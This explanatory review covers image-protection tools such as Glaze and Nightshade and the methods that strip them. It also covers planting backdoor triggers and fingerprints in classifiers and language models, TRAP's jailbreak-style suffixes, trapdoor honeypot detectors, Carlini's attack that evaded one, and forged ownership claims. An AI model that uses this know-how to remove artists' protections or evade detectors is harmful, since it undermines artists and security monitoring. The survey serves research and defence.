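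They chose Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze and Mist disturb the features that an image generator extracts from a picture. Anti-DreamBooth, originally meant to stop people making fake pictures of a particular person, targets a different part of the generator. Most image generators of this period are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Anti-DreamBooth makes a model worse at predicting what noise to remove.

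The researchers played the imitator in five ways. As a baseline, they fine-tuned a generator on the protected pictures without trying to remove anything. They also tried four removal methods:

- adding random noise, which drowns out some of the perturbation
- DiffPure, in which a diffusion model repairs a picture after someone has added noise to it
- noisy upscaling, which does the repair with a model made for enlarging pictures
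- IMPRESS++, which uses full access to the generator to search for a cleaner version of the picture

Three tools and five kinds of imitation made 15 combinations. The team ran each on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, with 18 training pictures per artist and ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse". For every prompt they also generated a rival picture with a model trained on the same artist's *unprotected* work. Five annotators compared each pair, judging style and quality in separate studies. The success rate for one artist is

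(1/50) · Σ over prompts · Σ over annotators · 1[prefers the picture made from protected art],

where the last term is 1 if the annotator prefers that picture and 0 otherwise, and 50 is ten prompts times five annotators. If a protection has no effect, the two pictures are equally good on average and annotators pick each about half the time. A score of 50% therefore means that copying protected art works as well as copying unprotected art. A very good protection would keep the score near zero. The score is purely relative, so it doesn't show whether either picture is a good imitation.

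Glaze scored about 30% with no removal attempt. Hönig and colleagues calculated from the figures in the original Glaze paper that the score should have been at most 10%. They attributed the gap to small differences between their fine-tuning program, a popular, publicly available one, and the one the Glaze team had used. If they are right, some imitators may have partly defeated Glaze without knowing it was there.

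Noisy upscaling was the best single method, with a median above 40% for each tool. It did about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). This matters because the Glaze team had dismissed an earlier removal method for working mainly on famous painters whose work the generator had already been trained on. IMPRESS++ did no better, even though it needs more access to the generator.

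The researchers also picked whichever of the four methods annotators liked most for each prompt. The resulting pictures beat those made from unprotected art for all three tools. This comparison allowed four tries with protected art but only one with unprotected art, so it doesn't show that removal improves the art. But a real imitator can also make several versions and keep the best, so the result fairly represents the threat to artists.

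The study has some weaknesses. Its generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, was the best open one when the three tools came out but was already old by 2024. The annotators were paid online workers, who are a reasonable panel if the worry is losing customers but may overlook faults that an art director would see. Most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools' limits, though a few agreed that the methods had copied their own styles. Protection also varied a lot between the ten artists, and removal worked worst for those whom the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures.

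Hönig and colleagues point out that their best methods used only techniques that existed before the protections did, so an imitator could have used them as soon as the protections were released. Mist 2.0 also failed against these methods. The Glaze team responded with Glaze 2.1, and *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a removal model on pictures protected with that version and reported promising results.

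### Learning from the public tool

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the method that had defeated Fawkes to remove protections from art. They ran the public tools on ordinary pictures and trained a model on the results to recognize each tool's perturbation. LightShed checks a new picture for a perturbation and, if it finds one, estimates and subtracts it. It detected 99.98% of the pictures poisoned with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones.

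This weakens Nightshade as a deterrent, because a company can clean the poisoned pictures and train on them instead of leaving them out. Nightshade's makers can't easily prevent this, because every artist needs a copy of the program, and any copy can produce training examples for a removal model without a secret that only artists hold.

The LightShed researchers say they want to help develop better protection, and their website offers the code only on request and only for research. That may slow down hobbyists, but it won't stop a company with its own engineers, because they have published the method.

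LightShed has to learn what a particular tool does. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a removal method that instead relies on an effect different protections have in common. A diffusion model usually converts a picture into a compressed internal form and can convert it back. An ordinary picture comes back nearly identical, but a protected one comes back noticeably different because its compressed form no longer describes it properly. The method repairs the compressed form until it matches the picture again. It beat three earlier removal methods without information about which protection the artist had used. The protections work by damaging the compressed form, so it may be hard to design one that avoids this effect.

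### General image models as removal tools

By 2026, removing a protection no longer required a specialised program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used plain-language prompts to ask five general image models (four open ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o) to "denoise" protected pictures. The models had no information about the protections. The eight case studies covered six schemes: Mist (in three of the studies), UnGANable (a tool against face editing) and four hidden marks for tracing pictures. The table gives one main result for each scheme.

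| Scheme | What the figure measures | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable (against face editing) | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 78% |
| Mist (against style mimicry) | Imitations with Van Gogh among a classifier's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| SIREN (traces pictures used for training) | Generated pictures traced to protected ones | 100% | 2% |
| PRC (marks generated pictures) | Marks detected | 100% | 26% |
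| Tree-Ring (marks generated pictures) | Marks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE (marks existing pictures) | Marks detected | 100% | 88% |

VINE resisted removal best because it hides its mark in broad, gradual changes, which image models tend to preserve. But it put much of the mark near the edges, and slightly cropping each picture reduced detection to 7%. Tree-Ring also resisted fairly well, though a specialised removal method combined with cropping worked better against it than the general models did. UnGANable was already weak, since simple smoothing restored 63% of the faces.

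The results for Mist are harder to interpret. The classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the imitations, so the generator may have learned only part of the style. In a small user study, 15 people compared generated pictures of cats. They judged more than 80% of the pictures made by training on images GPT-4o had cleaned to be better depictions of a cat than pictures made by training on images that had never had Mist. They preferred the pictures from these never-protected images to LightShed's results more than 85% of the time, so LightShed's success with Nightshade doesn't extend to every tool. In a second study with six people, GPT-4o also outperformed LightShed and noisy upscaling.

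However, participants saw no significant difference in quality between pictures made from clean images and pictures made from images still protected by Mist. The sample was small enough to miss a real difference, but Mist may also have done little harm in this test, leaving the models little to repair. Cats are also an easy subject, and a powerful model can redraw a cat well but lose the brushwork that an imitator wants. The study didn't test Glaze or Nightshade. It is strong evidence that general models can remove many kinds of faint signal, but weaker evidence about how well they preserve an unusual artist's style.

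The team then tried to build protections that would survive. After each step in computing the perturbation, they ran the picture through the removal model, so that the next step would favour changes that lasted. With UnGANable, the protection survived in only about 17% of 17 pictures. With SIREN, detection still fell from 99% to zero. In both cases the computation almost stopped improving. These failures show that protectors can't simply add the removal model to their existing programs, but two failures with one approach don't prove that a lasting perturbation is impossible. The researchers thought VINE's broad changes were worth pursuing.

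*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found a related weakness in protection against editing. Perturbations computed on one kind of image model often failed on models with a different design, so an opponent could clean the picture with one of those models. After one successful cleaning, the opponent could edit the picture as often as they liked with any model, including the one the protection was designed to stop.

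### Perturbations that helped the editor

A perturbation may sometimes help the opponent even if nobody removes it. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) protected photographs with PhotoGuard and paintings with Mist and Glaze. They then edited the protected and unprotected versions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored how well each result matched the written instruction.

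On about 8,000 photographs, the edit of the protected version matched the instruction at least as well as the edit of the unprotected version in 54% to 68% of cases, depending on the score and on how much the instruction changed the scene. When the instruction was to change a photo into a famous art style, the figure was 68% or 78% for PhotoGuard, depending on the score, and between 54% and 57% for Mist and Glaze.

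The researchers attribute this to how diffusion models edit. A model adds noise to a picture and then removes it, guided by the instruction. It tends to keep the clean areas and fill noisy ones with new content. A perturbation leaves extra noise in the picture, which gives the instruction more influence over the result. Ordinary random noise had the same effect, which supports the explanation.

The figures for Mist and Glaze are only a little above the 50% expected from chance, and they include ties. Glaze is also meant to interfere with fine-tuning, which this experiment didn't involve. Editors also want more than an edit that follows the instruction. Someone making a fake photo of a politician at a party needs to keep the politician's face, but an edit that replaces it with another face could still score well. The PhotoGuard results are large enough to worry about, though, and they suggest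 that its makers should check whether it helps editors before recommending it to the public.

### Worthless, or only temporary?

All this shows that an opponent with enough patience can probably get past a published perturbation. It doesn't follow that the perturbation was useless in the meantime. Let T be the time between publication and the moment when the opponent actually uses a working removal tool. Let h(t) be the harm that the protection prevents at time t, and let C be what the protection costs its user. It is worth having if

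∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt > C.

The second-mover argument shows that a protection is unlikely to last forever, but the harm it prevents before then depends on the case. The outlook is poor for faces, because a stalker or a police force may want to identify someone many years after she posts a photo, and better recognisers arrived within months. An illustrator may lose most of her potential income from a new series in its first year, so even short-lived protection could be valuable. Protection is worth less for pictures that a company stores for later training, because the company can remove it from the whole collection when it needs the pictures.

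Hönig and colleagues would answer that T was zero for Glaze, since the means of removal already existed. That is true for a well-informed imitator, but T depends on what imitators actually do, and none of these studies measured how many clean their pictures first. General image models have probably made removal more common, because anyone can type a request to "denoise" a picture. Some people may remove a protection by accident while tidying up or enlarging their training images.

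Cost matters more for large collections. The GPT-4o experiments used only small samples because of the price. At one cent per picture, a company would pay $6 million to clean a collection of 600 million. If only a small fraction of the pictures had protection, a detector as accurate as LightShed would cut that to almost nothing, since the company would clean only the protected ones. Researchers could report the price of detection and cleaning per million pictures, along with how much damage the protection still does to a model trained on the cleaned pictures.

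C includes the visible damage to the picture and the time spent protecting it, but the critics worry most about a false sense of security. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that some people would never have posted their photos if they hadn't trusted Fawkes, and that they end up with less privacy than before. Hönig and colleagues make the same point about artists. The argument is plausible, but neither team measured the effect. A survey could measure how much more artists post after installing Glaze. More posting isn't necessarily a loss, since it also brings them work.

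Better information would reduce this problem, because the tools that Hönig and colleagues tested gave artists no way to check how vulnerable their own pictures were. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) partly addresses this with PATINA, a method that predicts how strong a perturbation each picture needs. By one automatic score, PATINA kept 96% of the fifth of artworks that were hardest to protect above a chosen protection threshold, compared with 43% when every picture got the same strength. It also made the perturbation less visible on pictures that were easy to protect. An artist could use such a prediction to decide what to post, but it can't account for removal tools that don't exist yet.

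The most useful missing figure is how many imitators use removal tools. Researchers could collect style-copying models from the websites where people share them, ask their makers how they prepared the training pictures, and repeat the survey after each new version of Glaze. If most makers still did nothing to the pictures a year after a removal method became public, T would be long enough to help many artists. If most cleaned their pictures within weeks, or did so routinely without thinking about Glaze, it would be hard to justify asking artists to accept visible damage to their work.

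## The case for secret triggers: proving that a model was copied

The second-mover argument is weaker when the protector wants evidence of copying rather than a way to prevent it. Unlike an artist, who has to publish her perturbation, a company that plants a backdoor in its own model can keep the trigger secret for years. If it suspects that a rival's service runs on a copy, it can choose when to send the service some triggers and check the answers. The rival may have tried to remove any backdoor but can't tell whether it succeeded. As Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) argued in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, every further attempt also risks making the copied model worse.

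A large neural network has more parameters than its task requires, so it can learn odd responses to a few inputs and still work normally. Attackers use this spare capacity to hide backdoors. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed that the model's owner use it to sign the model. Their idea drew on the first backdoor attack, from 2017. Baum (2018) explained the idea in a blog post for non-specialists. More recently, in *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argued that backdoors are not inherently malicious and listed proof of a model's identity among four good uses. Their trigger goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service's operator gives the model. It is therefore a poor test of a stolen copy, because the thief controls the system prompt.

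*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) describes why companies might want such evidence. In January 2024, somebody anonymously uploaded an unidentified language model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. Asking a model what it is isn't reliable. Mixtral, one of Mistral's models, answered that it was a chatbot from Facebook's research lab, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that it was Anthropic's Claude when instructed to in its system prompt.

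### Planting the triggers and sealing the evidence

Adi and colleagues designed their method for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. The protector collects 100 abstract images unrelated to the model's task and gives each a random label. One of the team's images got the label "automobile".
2. She trains the model on its ordinary data together with these triggers until it gives the labels she chose.
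3. She publishes a dated *commitment* to the triggers and labels, without revealing them.
4. If she suspects a copy, she opens the commitment in front of a judge, who runs the triggers through the suspect model and counts the matches.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The protector combines her secret x with a random string r to compute a code

c = Com(x, r).

She publishes the code c and keeps the secret x and the random string r to herself. When she reveals them later, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives c. The scheme must be *hiding*, so that nobody can work out x from c, and *binding*, so that she can't later find a different secret that fits the same code. She can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. She needs the random string because a classifier may have only ten labels, and without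 it an opponent could compute the code for each label and see which one matched.

Without a commitment, the test would prove very little. Anyone can show a model 100 strange images, write down its answers and claim to have planted them. A commitment made before the suspect model existed rules out this trick, though subtler false claims are still possible. The judge also has to check that the labels are wrong or arbitrary, because any accurate model would give the correct ones.

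The team required a marked model to be as accurate as an unmarked one on normal inputs. The mark must also be *persistent*, meaning that an opponent who knows the method but not the triggers can't remove it with much less work than training a new model. It must be *unforgeable*, so that someone who has seen only the published commitment can't convince a judge that the model is theirs. Finally, nobody should be able to prepare a set of triggers that matches models they have never seen.

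Adi and colleagues proved that combining a backdoor with a commitment scheme gives a mark with these properties if the backdoor is hard enough to remove. They assumed that condition, so only experiments can show whether backdoors in real networks meet it.

The protector can normally use a set of triggers only once, because opening the commitment reveals them, and an opponent who learns them can train the model to answer differently. This isn't a serious problem if the judge keeps them secret. The protector could also plant several sets and reveal one at a time, but too many would reduce the model's accuracy. The team sketched a third option, based on a *zero-knowledge* proof, that would let her show that the triggers work without revealing them, but left a practical version to future work.

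### The probability of a chance match

Suppose that a classifier has ten labels and the protector has planted 100 triggers. An unrelated model should match about ten of them by luck. If X is the number of matches, the probability of at least 50 is

P(X ≥ 50) = Σ (from k = 50 to 100) C(100, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²⁴,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 100. That is about 6 in 10²⁴. Even if the protector tested a million unrelated models, the chance of a single false match would be only about 6 in 10¹⁸. She can therefore lose half her triggers to an opponent's changes and still have very strong evidence.

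The calculation assumes that the matches are independent, each with a probability of one in ten. Random labels make this true even though an unrelated model might call most abstract images a frog. A model that always answered "frog" would match only the triggers given that label, which is still about ten. The protector must draw each label separately, with equal chances, and without reference to the suspect model. The figure would be invalid if she chose labels that seemed to suit the images, or if the other developer had trained on the same triggers and labels. A cheat could make many commitments and open only the luckiest one, but even a thousand sets would raise the probability only to about 6 in 10²¹.

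The team's unmarked models matched about as many triggers as expected: 7% on a dataset with ten labels, 1% on one with 100 labels, and none on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The marked models matched all the triggers.

### What happened when the team kept training

The marks barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with ten labels, a marked model classified 93.8% of the ordinary test images correctly and an unmarked one 93.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 66.5% and 66.6%.

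To test whether an opponent could remove the mark, the team fine-tuned the marked models in four ways. They updated either the last layer or the whole network, and started the last layer from either its existing values or random ones. They assumed the opponent had as much data and training time as the original developer. This was generous, because somebody with those resources could train their own model and wouldn't need to steal one.

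How well the mark survived fine-tuning depended on when the protector planted it. If the triggers were included in training from the start, the model still gave the assigned labels for nearly all of them after each kind of fine-tuning. Triggers added to a finished model were easier to erase, especially on CIFAR-100, where retraining the whole network with a new last layer removed most of them. The team also added a second set of triggers to a model that already had one, as a thief might. After further training, the original set still worked, but the newer one had weakened.

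The mark was weaker when the opponent reused the model for a different task. After the team retrained marked models on another set of pictures, 72% of the triggers still worked in the CIFAR-10 model and 62% in the CIFAR-100 model. Only 24% still worked when they moved an ImageNet model to CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so that is still far more than chance would produce.

However, a model for a new task has new labels, so the team had to put the original output layer back before testing. The protector needs the model's parameters to do that, so she can't do it through a rival's website. The chance calculation is also less reliable here, because the output layer she puts back was trained on her triggers.

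These tests used ordinary fine-tuning. They are good evidence that a mark survives an opponent who adapts a stolen model for their own use, but weaker evidence that it survives one who tries to find the triggers or block the answers.

### Using a model's own mistakes as its fingerprint

A protector may not want to change her model, or may have released it before she thought about theft. She can instead look for inputs on which it already behaves unusually. Adversarial examples are good candidates because they lie near the *decision boundary*, where the model switches from one label to another. Two good models give an obvious picture of a cat the same label, but their boundaries differ slightly.

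Le Merrer and colleagues used this idea early, although their method, frontier stitching, alters the model a little. They perturb ordinary images with the fast gradient sign method and collect 100, half of which fool the model and half nearly do. They then fine-tune the model until it classifies all 100 correctly, which moves its decision boundary slightly around each image. A suspect model that also classifies most of them correctly is probably a copy.

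They assumed that an unrelated model would get each image right with probability one half, and counted a suspect model as a copy if it made fewer than 42 errors. This gives a false match rate of just under 5%, so a protector who tested 20 unrelated models would expect about one false accusation. She could set a stricter limit, but the assumption of one half is also unreliable. The expected answers are the correct ones, so an unrelated model that resists perturbations better will match more of them. In the team's tests, faint perturbations produced false matches, which disappeared only at the strongest setting.

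The tests used three small networks that read handwritten digits. One still made fewer than four errors on average after the team deleted 75% of its parameters. Another, with a different design, lost its mark after the team deleted half of its parameters, though it still read 98.7% of digits correctly. Whether such a mark survives seems to depend a lot on the kind of network.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, proposed a method that leaves the model alone. It picks two labels, i and j, and searches for an input x that minimises

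ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x)),

where the maximum is over all other labels t. Zᵢ is the model's raw score for label i, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The first term reaches zero when the score for j is at least k above the score for i. The second reaches zero when no third label scores higher than i. The search therefore ends at a point just on j's side of the boundary between the two labels. The protector records 100 such points with the model's answers, and treats a suspect as a possible copy if it gives the same answer on a large enough share of them.

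If the margin k is too small, a slightly altered copy will give different answers, and if it is too large, unrelated models will start to give the same answers. Cao and colleagues tested between 10 and 15 altered copies on each of three datasets, including fine-tuned versions and versions with many parameters removed. They reported that IPGuard recognised the copies and didn't flag unrelated models, even ones with the same design and training data.

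Without random labels, though, the protector can't calculate the probability of a false match from first principles and has to estimate it by testing unrelated models. Cao and colleagues used 80 of these on each of the two smaller datasets, and finding no false matches among 80 models is still compatible with a true rate of 3% or 4%. IPGuard is therefore more useful for deciding whether to investigate than for settling a dispute. Cao and colleagues expected owners to collect other evidence before going to court.

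TRAP applies the approach to language models and again uses a randomly chosen answer. The protector prompts a model for a random string of four digits and adds a suffix, a short run of odd-looking text. The suffix makes her own model reply with a number she drew in advance, such as 4713, but does not steer other models toward that number. She computes the suffix with a technique that attackers invented to make chatbots ignore their safety rules. She can do this after releasing the model, as long as she has its parameters.

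At first, the search put the answer in the suffix. One suffix contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and a different model also produced 4713 from it. Gubri and colleagues therefore banned digits and 445 words related to numbers. With four-digit answers, the three models they tested gave the chosen number in 95% to 100% of attempts, and other models did so at most 0.2% of the time. Suffixes that worked on a smaller model never produced the chosen number from a larger model in the same family. Using several suffixes would reduce false matches further, provided that a model that matches one by chance isn't more likely to match the next.

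TRAP worked less well when the service's operator had changed the system prompt, as most commercial operators do. An operator could also block TRAP with a filter that rejects improbable text, since no normal customer would type its suffix.

Research on identifying language models has continued with *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), which covers 19 models, including several versions of Llama and Qwen. Its control tasks include writing a story and rewriting a passage.

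### Training fingerprints into language models

Most work on language models has returned to planted triggers, since a protector can choose ones that look more natural or last longer. Researchers call each pair of a trigger and its reply a fingerprint. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one of the first methods for modern chatbots. The trigger is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random pieces of text, followed by an instruction to treat it as a fingerprint. The reply is always the Japanese word for hedgehog. The team used ten triggers in most tests and mixed in five ordinary examples for each trigger to keep the model from producing nonsense. Training took under a minute for a model with 13 billion parameters.

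The team then fine-tuned the marked models on popular collections of instructions and conversations, and checked how many triggers still worked. With plain training, only 32% to 44% of the fingerprints survived in ten of the eleven models. All of them survived in every model when the team instead trained an *adapter*, a small extra component that the protector keeps private and attaches when she tests a suspect. But attaching it requires the suspect model's parameters, which a rival who offers only a chat service won't hand over.

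The team got better results with such services by writing the trigger as a conversation in which a user asks the assistant to decrypt a message, and by training the model only to give the reply, not to memorise the jumbled text. After fine-tuning, all the fingerprints survived in 11 of 12 cases and 75% in the other. Four of the 12 models also gave the secret reply to some inputs that resembled the trigger, in one case 36% of the time, so an opponent who guessed the general format might discover it. Because every trigger has the same reply, ten matches aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, as they would be with Adi's random labels.

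Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that ten fingerprints are far too few. A protector should assume that each fingerprint becomes public once she uses it, because the operator can record her question and block it in future. She may also want to give each customer a differently marked copy so that she can tell who leaked the model. Earlier methods couldn't provide enough usable fingerprints, because operators can easily filter out gibberish triggers, and natural English triggers with random replies noticeably damaged the model once there were more than 256.

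The damage comes from forcing the model to give replies that it considers almost impossible. Nasery and colleagues choose replies that are unusual but sensible:

1. A language model writes a normal English sentence, or the start of one, to serve as the trigger.
2. The model to be marked ranks every possible next word by probability.
3. The program sets aside the most likely words, which together account for 80% of the probability.
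4. It picks the reply at random from the next three words on the list.

A small adjustment is enough to make the model output such a word. The team put 24,576 fingerprints into an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama without significantly lowering its scores on standard tests. The table shows how many fingerprints survived when this team and the team behind the instructional method fine-tuned marked models.

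| Fingerprint | Survived fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Instructional, plain training | 32–44% in ten of eleven models |
| Instructional, private adapter | 100% |
| Instructional, conversation format | 100% in 11 of 12 cases, 75% in one |
| English trigger with random reply, 1,024 inserted | 9% |
| Unusual but sensible reply, 1,024 inserted | 77% |
| Unusual but sensible reply, 8,192 inserted | over 60% |

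The two teams used different models and data, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Nasery and colleagues also limited the training to preserve the model's general ability. Without those limits, 97% of the 1,024 fingerprints survived, but the model's average test score fell from 61.1 to 58.0. Adding more fingerprints lowers the survival rate but increases the total number that survive. With 8,192 fingerprints, 60% survived, which is almost 5,000.

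Choosing a reply from only three words makes a lucky match more likely. If the protector tests M fingerprints and claims the model when at least m match, the probability of a false claim is at most

exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/3)²).

The chance that an unrelated model would match at least 60 of 100 fingerprints is at most about 7 in 10 million. For 500 of 1,000, it is less than 1 in 10²⁴. The evidence is much stronger in the second case despite the lower share of matches, so a large supply of fingerprints can make up for a modest survival rate. The bound is cautious because it allows an unrelated model to match a third of the time, while the original model gave the chosen word an average probability of only 1.4% before training. As with Adi's labels, the calculation holds only if the protector made her random choices honestly and kept them secret.

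A large supply of fingerprints also helps against customers who work together. If every copy had entirely different fingerprints, three customers could run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagreed. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that any three have some in common. When a suspect service gives a secret reply, every copy with that fingerprint gets a point, and the protector accuses the holder of the copy with the most points. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three customers working together, this method almost always identified one of the three once each copy had about 500 fingerprints. The number required rises steeply as the group grows, but a larger group must also run more copies for every question.

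People often merge models by averaging their parameters to combine their abilities, which can dilute a fingerprint that only one of the models contains. Nasery and colleagues discuss countermeasures and cite a method that simulates merging while planting fingerprints, so that they are more likely to survive it. Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning may not survive merging, so a protector should test them against both before relying on them.

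All these methods work best when the opponent has taken the model itself. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that an opponent can instead send a service many questions and train a new model to imitate the answers. The opponent's questions don't include the secret triggers, so the new model may not learn the replies to them.

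## The case that planted weaknesses help other attackers

Critics of planted backdoors argue that other attackers could exploit a flaw even if it was planted deliberately. Making a backdoor strong enough to be useful may also make it detectable. Once judges or customers accept a planted response as evidence, people have a reason to fake one.

A planted flaw can fail in four ways:

- An opponent finds it and avoids it.
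- An opponent removes it.
- Somebody other than the protector activates it.
- Somebody imitates it to support a lie.

### How a trapdoor catches attacks

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), Shan, Wenger and colleagues proposed planting flaws in image classifiers to catch people who attack them. Researchers had repeatedly broken defences that tried to stop attackers from finding adversarial perturbations. The team, which later built Fawkes and Glaze, decided to let attackers find one, but to choose it in advance. The planted flaw acts as a *honeypot*, a security term for an attractive target meant to expose whoever attacks it.

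Suppose that a model reads traffic signs, and the defender wants to know when someone tries to make it mistake another sign for a speed limit sign. She blends a faint square of random noise into the corner of some training images and labels them all "speed limit". She then trains the model to minimise

ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · ℓ(F(x + Δ), yₜ).

F is the model, ℓ is the loss, x is an ordinary image and y its correct label. Δ is the noise pattern, yₜ is the label "speed limit", and λ sets how much the second task counts. The result is a backdoor that the noise pattern triggers. The team calls it a *trapdoor*.

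An attacker who computes a perturbation looks for the easiest small change that produces the wrong label. The trapdoor is usually easier to find than any natural weakness, so the attacker's perturbation tends to have the same effect inside the model as Δ. The defender has already recorded that effect by averaging the model's internal activations, g, over many images with the pattern:

S = average of g(x + Δ).

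When a new image arrives, a detector measures how closely its activations match this signature S and raises an alarm if the similarity is above a threshold.

The team tested the defence against six attack methods on handwritten digits, traffic signs, small pictures of objects, and the faces of 1,283 people. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. The model's accuracy on normal images fell by at most about one percentage point. That many false alarms would be a nuisance in a busy system, but with 2% false alarms the detector still caught at least 88% of attacks.

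Removing the trapdoor from a copy of the model didn't help the attacker, who still had to fool the defender's model with its trapdoor in place. The team trained the trapdoor out of a copy, but perturbations computed on that copy fooled the original at most 6.7% of the time.

### Carlini's attacks and the defenders' response

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, avoided the trapdoor instead. He had offered to test the defence after a conference accepted the paper describing it. He measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The defenders had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks.

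Carlini first searched for a perturbation δ that maximised

ℓ(F(x + δ), y) − λ · sim(g(x + δ), S).

The first term of the attack's formula rewards a wrong answer, and the second penalises similarity to the trapdoor's signature. The attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The defenders had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain why it worked for him.

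His improved attack alternated between the two goals. While the model still gave the right answer, he pushed the image towards a wrong one. Once the answer was wrong, he worked only on making the image look less like the trapdoor. He also kept the first kind of step from making detection more likely. If a is the direction that most increases the model's error and b is the direction that most increases similarity to the trapdoor, the step follows

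a − b · (a · b) / ‖b‖²,

which is a with its component along b removed. The AUC fell to 0.02. Even when the detector flagged 10% of normal images, it caught none of the adversarial ones.

An AUC of 0.02 means the adversarial images resembled the trapdoor less than normal images did. A defender could flag images with unusually low similarity, but the attacker could then aim for the normal range.

The attack also worked without knowledge of the secret signature. Carlini ran an ordinary attack on many images and averaged the activations it produced. Since the trapdoor attracts ordinary attacks, this average is a good estimate of the signature. The defender can't easily fix this by hiding the signature better, because the attacks that the trapdoor attracts reveal it. The whole break took two and a half hours from Carlini's first look at the code.

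Shan and colleagues described both versions of the attack in their final paper and tried two remedies on the digit classifier. Checking a random 5% of the model's neurons instead of all of them reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 90% to 40% for an attacker who knew the signature. Planting several trapdoors per label helped only slightly by itself. Together, the two remedies reduced the success rate to below 40% for an attacker who had to estimate the signature.

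A 40% success rate is still high. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, although the failures might alert the defender. The team said much more work was needed, and Carlini didn't test the amended version. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later described an attack on a version that ignored a random sample of neurons. The defence's creators confirmed that the resulting images evaded their detector.

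### When somebody else activates the flaw

Shan and colleagues also proved that a trapdoor makes some attacks more reliable. If the trapdoor works on a fraction 1 − μ of inputs, any perturbation with nearly the same effect inside the model succeeds at least that often. They saw this as an advantage, because the detector recognises these attacks. But it helps only while the detector is running and attackers can't study it. The team assumed that the defender would keep the detector secure and replace both the detector and the trapdoor after a leak.

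A trapdoor gives little extra help to an attacker who has the model and can compute perturbations, because such attacks succeeded over 90% of the time on unprotected models too. It may help a less skilled attacker more, because the same faint pattern works on almost any image, and anyone who learns it can reuse it without further computation.

The flaw can also spread to copies of the model. When the team trained a substitute model on a protected model's outputs, the substitute inherited the trapdoor. If a company copied a traffic sign reader this way, it would get the flaw without the detector, and its customers would be exposed to a weakness that somebody else had planted.

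The fingerprints planted in language models are less dangerous. *ForgetMark* (2026) reports that harmless inputs sometimes trigger them, but a chatbot that unexpectedly answers "hedgehog" does little damage. A protector can therefore limit the risk by planting a response that is useful only as a signature. A trapdoor defence can't do this, because it has to imitate the mistake an attacker wants.

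### How a false ownership claim works

The ownership protocol in the previous section protects an honest developer from a thief. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, asked whether it also protects an honest developer from a dishonest accuser. Their accuser wants to claim models that other people trained independently, including models that don't exist yet. She prepares as follows:

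1. She trains a model of her own and several helper models on the kind of data that other developers are likely to use.
2. She perturbs ordinary images until all these models misread them.
3. She records the wrong labels and publishes a dated commitment to the images and labels.
4. When a competitor releases a model, she opens the commitment and accuses the competitor of theft.

To find images that will also fool a stranger's model, she maximises the combined loss

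ℓ(F_A(x̂), y) + Σ β_F · ℓ(F(x̂), y).

F_A is her own model, x̂ is the perturbed image, and y is its true label. The sum runs over the helper models F, with weights β_F. She relies on the perturbation transferring from these models to the competitor's, much as artists rely on it transferring from a surrogate model.

A commitment proves when she chose her triggers, but not how. If she chose images that most models misread in the same way, the chance that an unrelated model matches each trigger may be over 90% instead of 10%, which would invalidate a figure such as 6 in 10²⁴.

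The table shows results for Adi and colleagues' method when the accuser and the innocent developer used different training data and model designs. The first two columns come from honest triggers and the last from dishonest ones.

| Task | Highest match by an unrelated model | Lowest match by a real copy | Match by the innocent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Ten ImageNet categories | 15.0% | 32.0% | 72.6% |
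| Faces (Amazon Rekognition) | 25.7% | 59.0% | 68.4% |

In all three tasks, the innocent model matched more of the dishonest triggers than the least similar real copy did of the honest ones. The Amazon result is striking because the team knew nothing about the commercial service's design or training data. But the face task had only two possible answers, so a 68% match is much less remarkable than it would be with ten.

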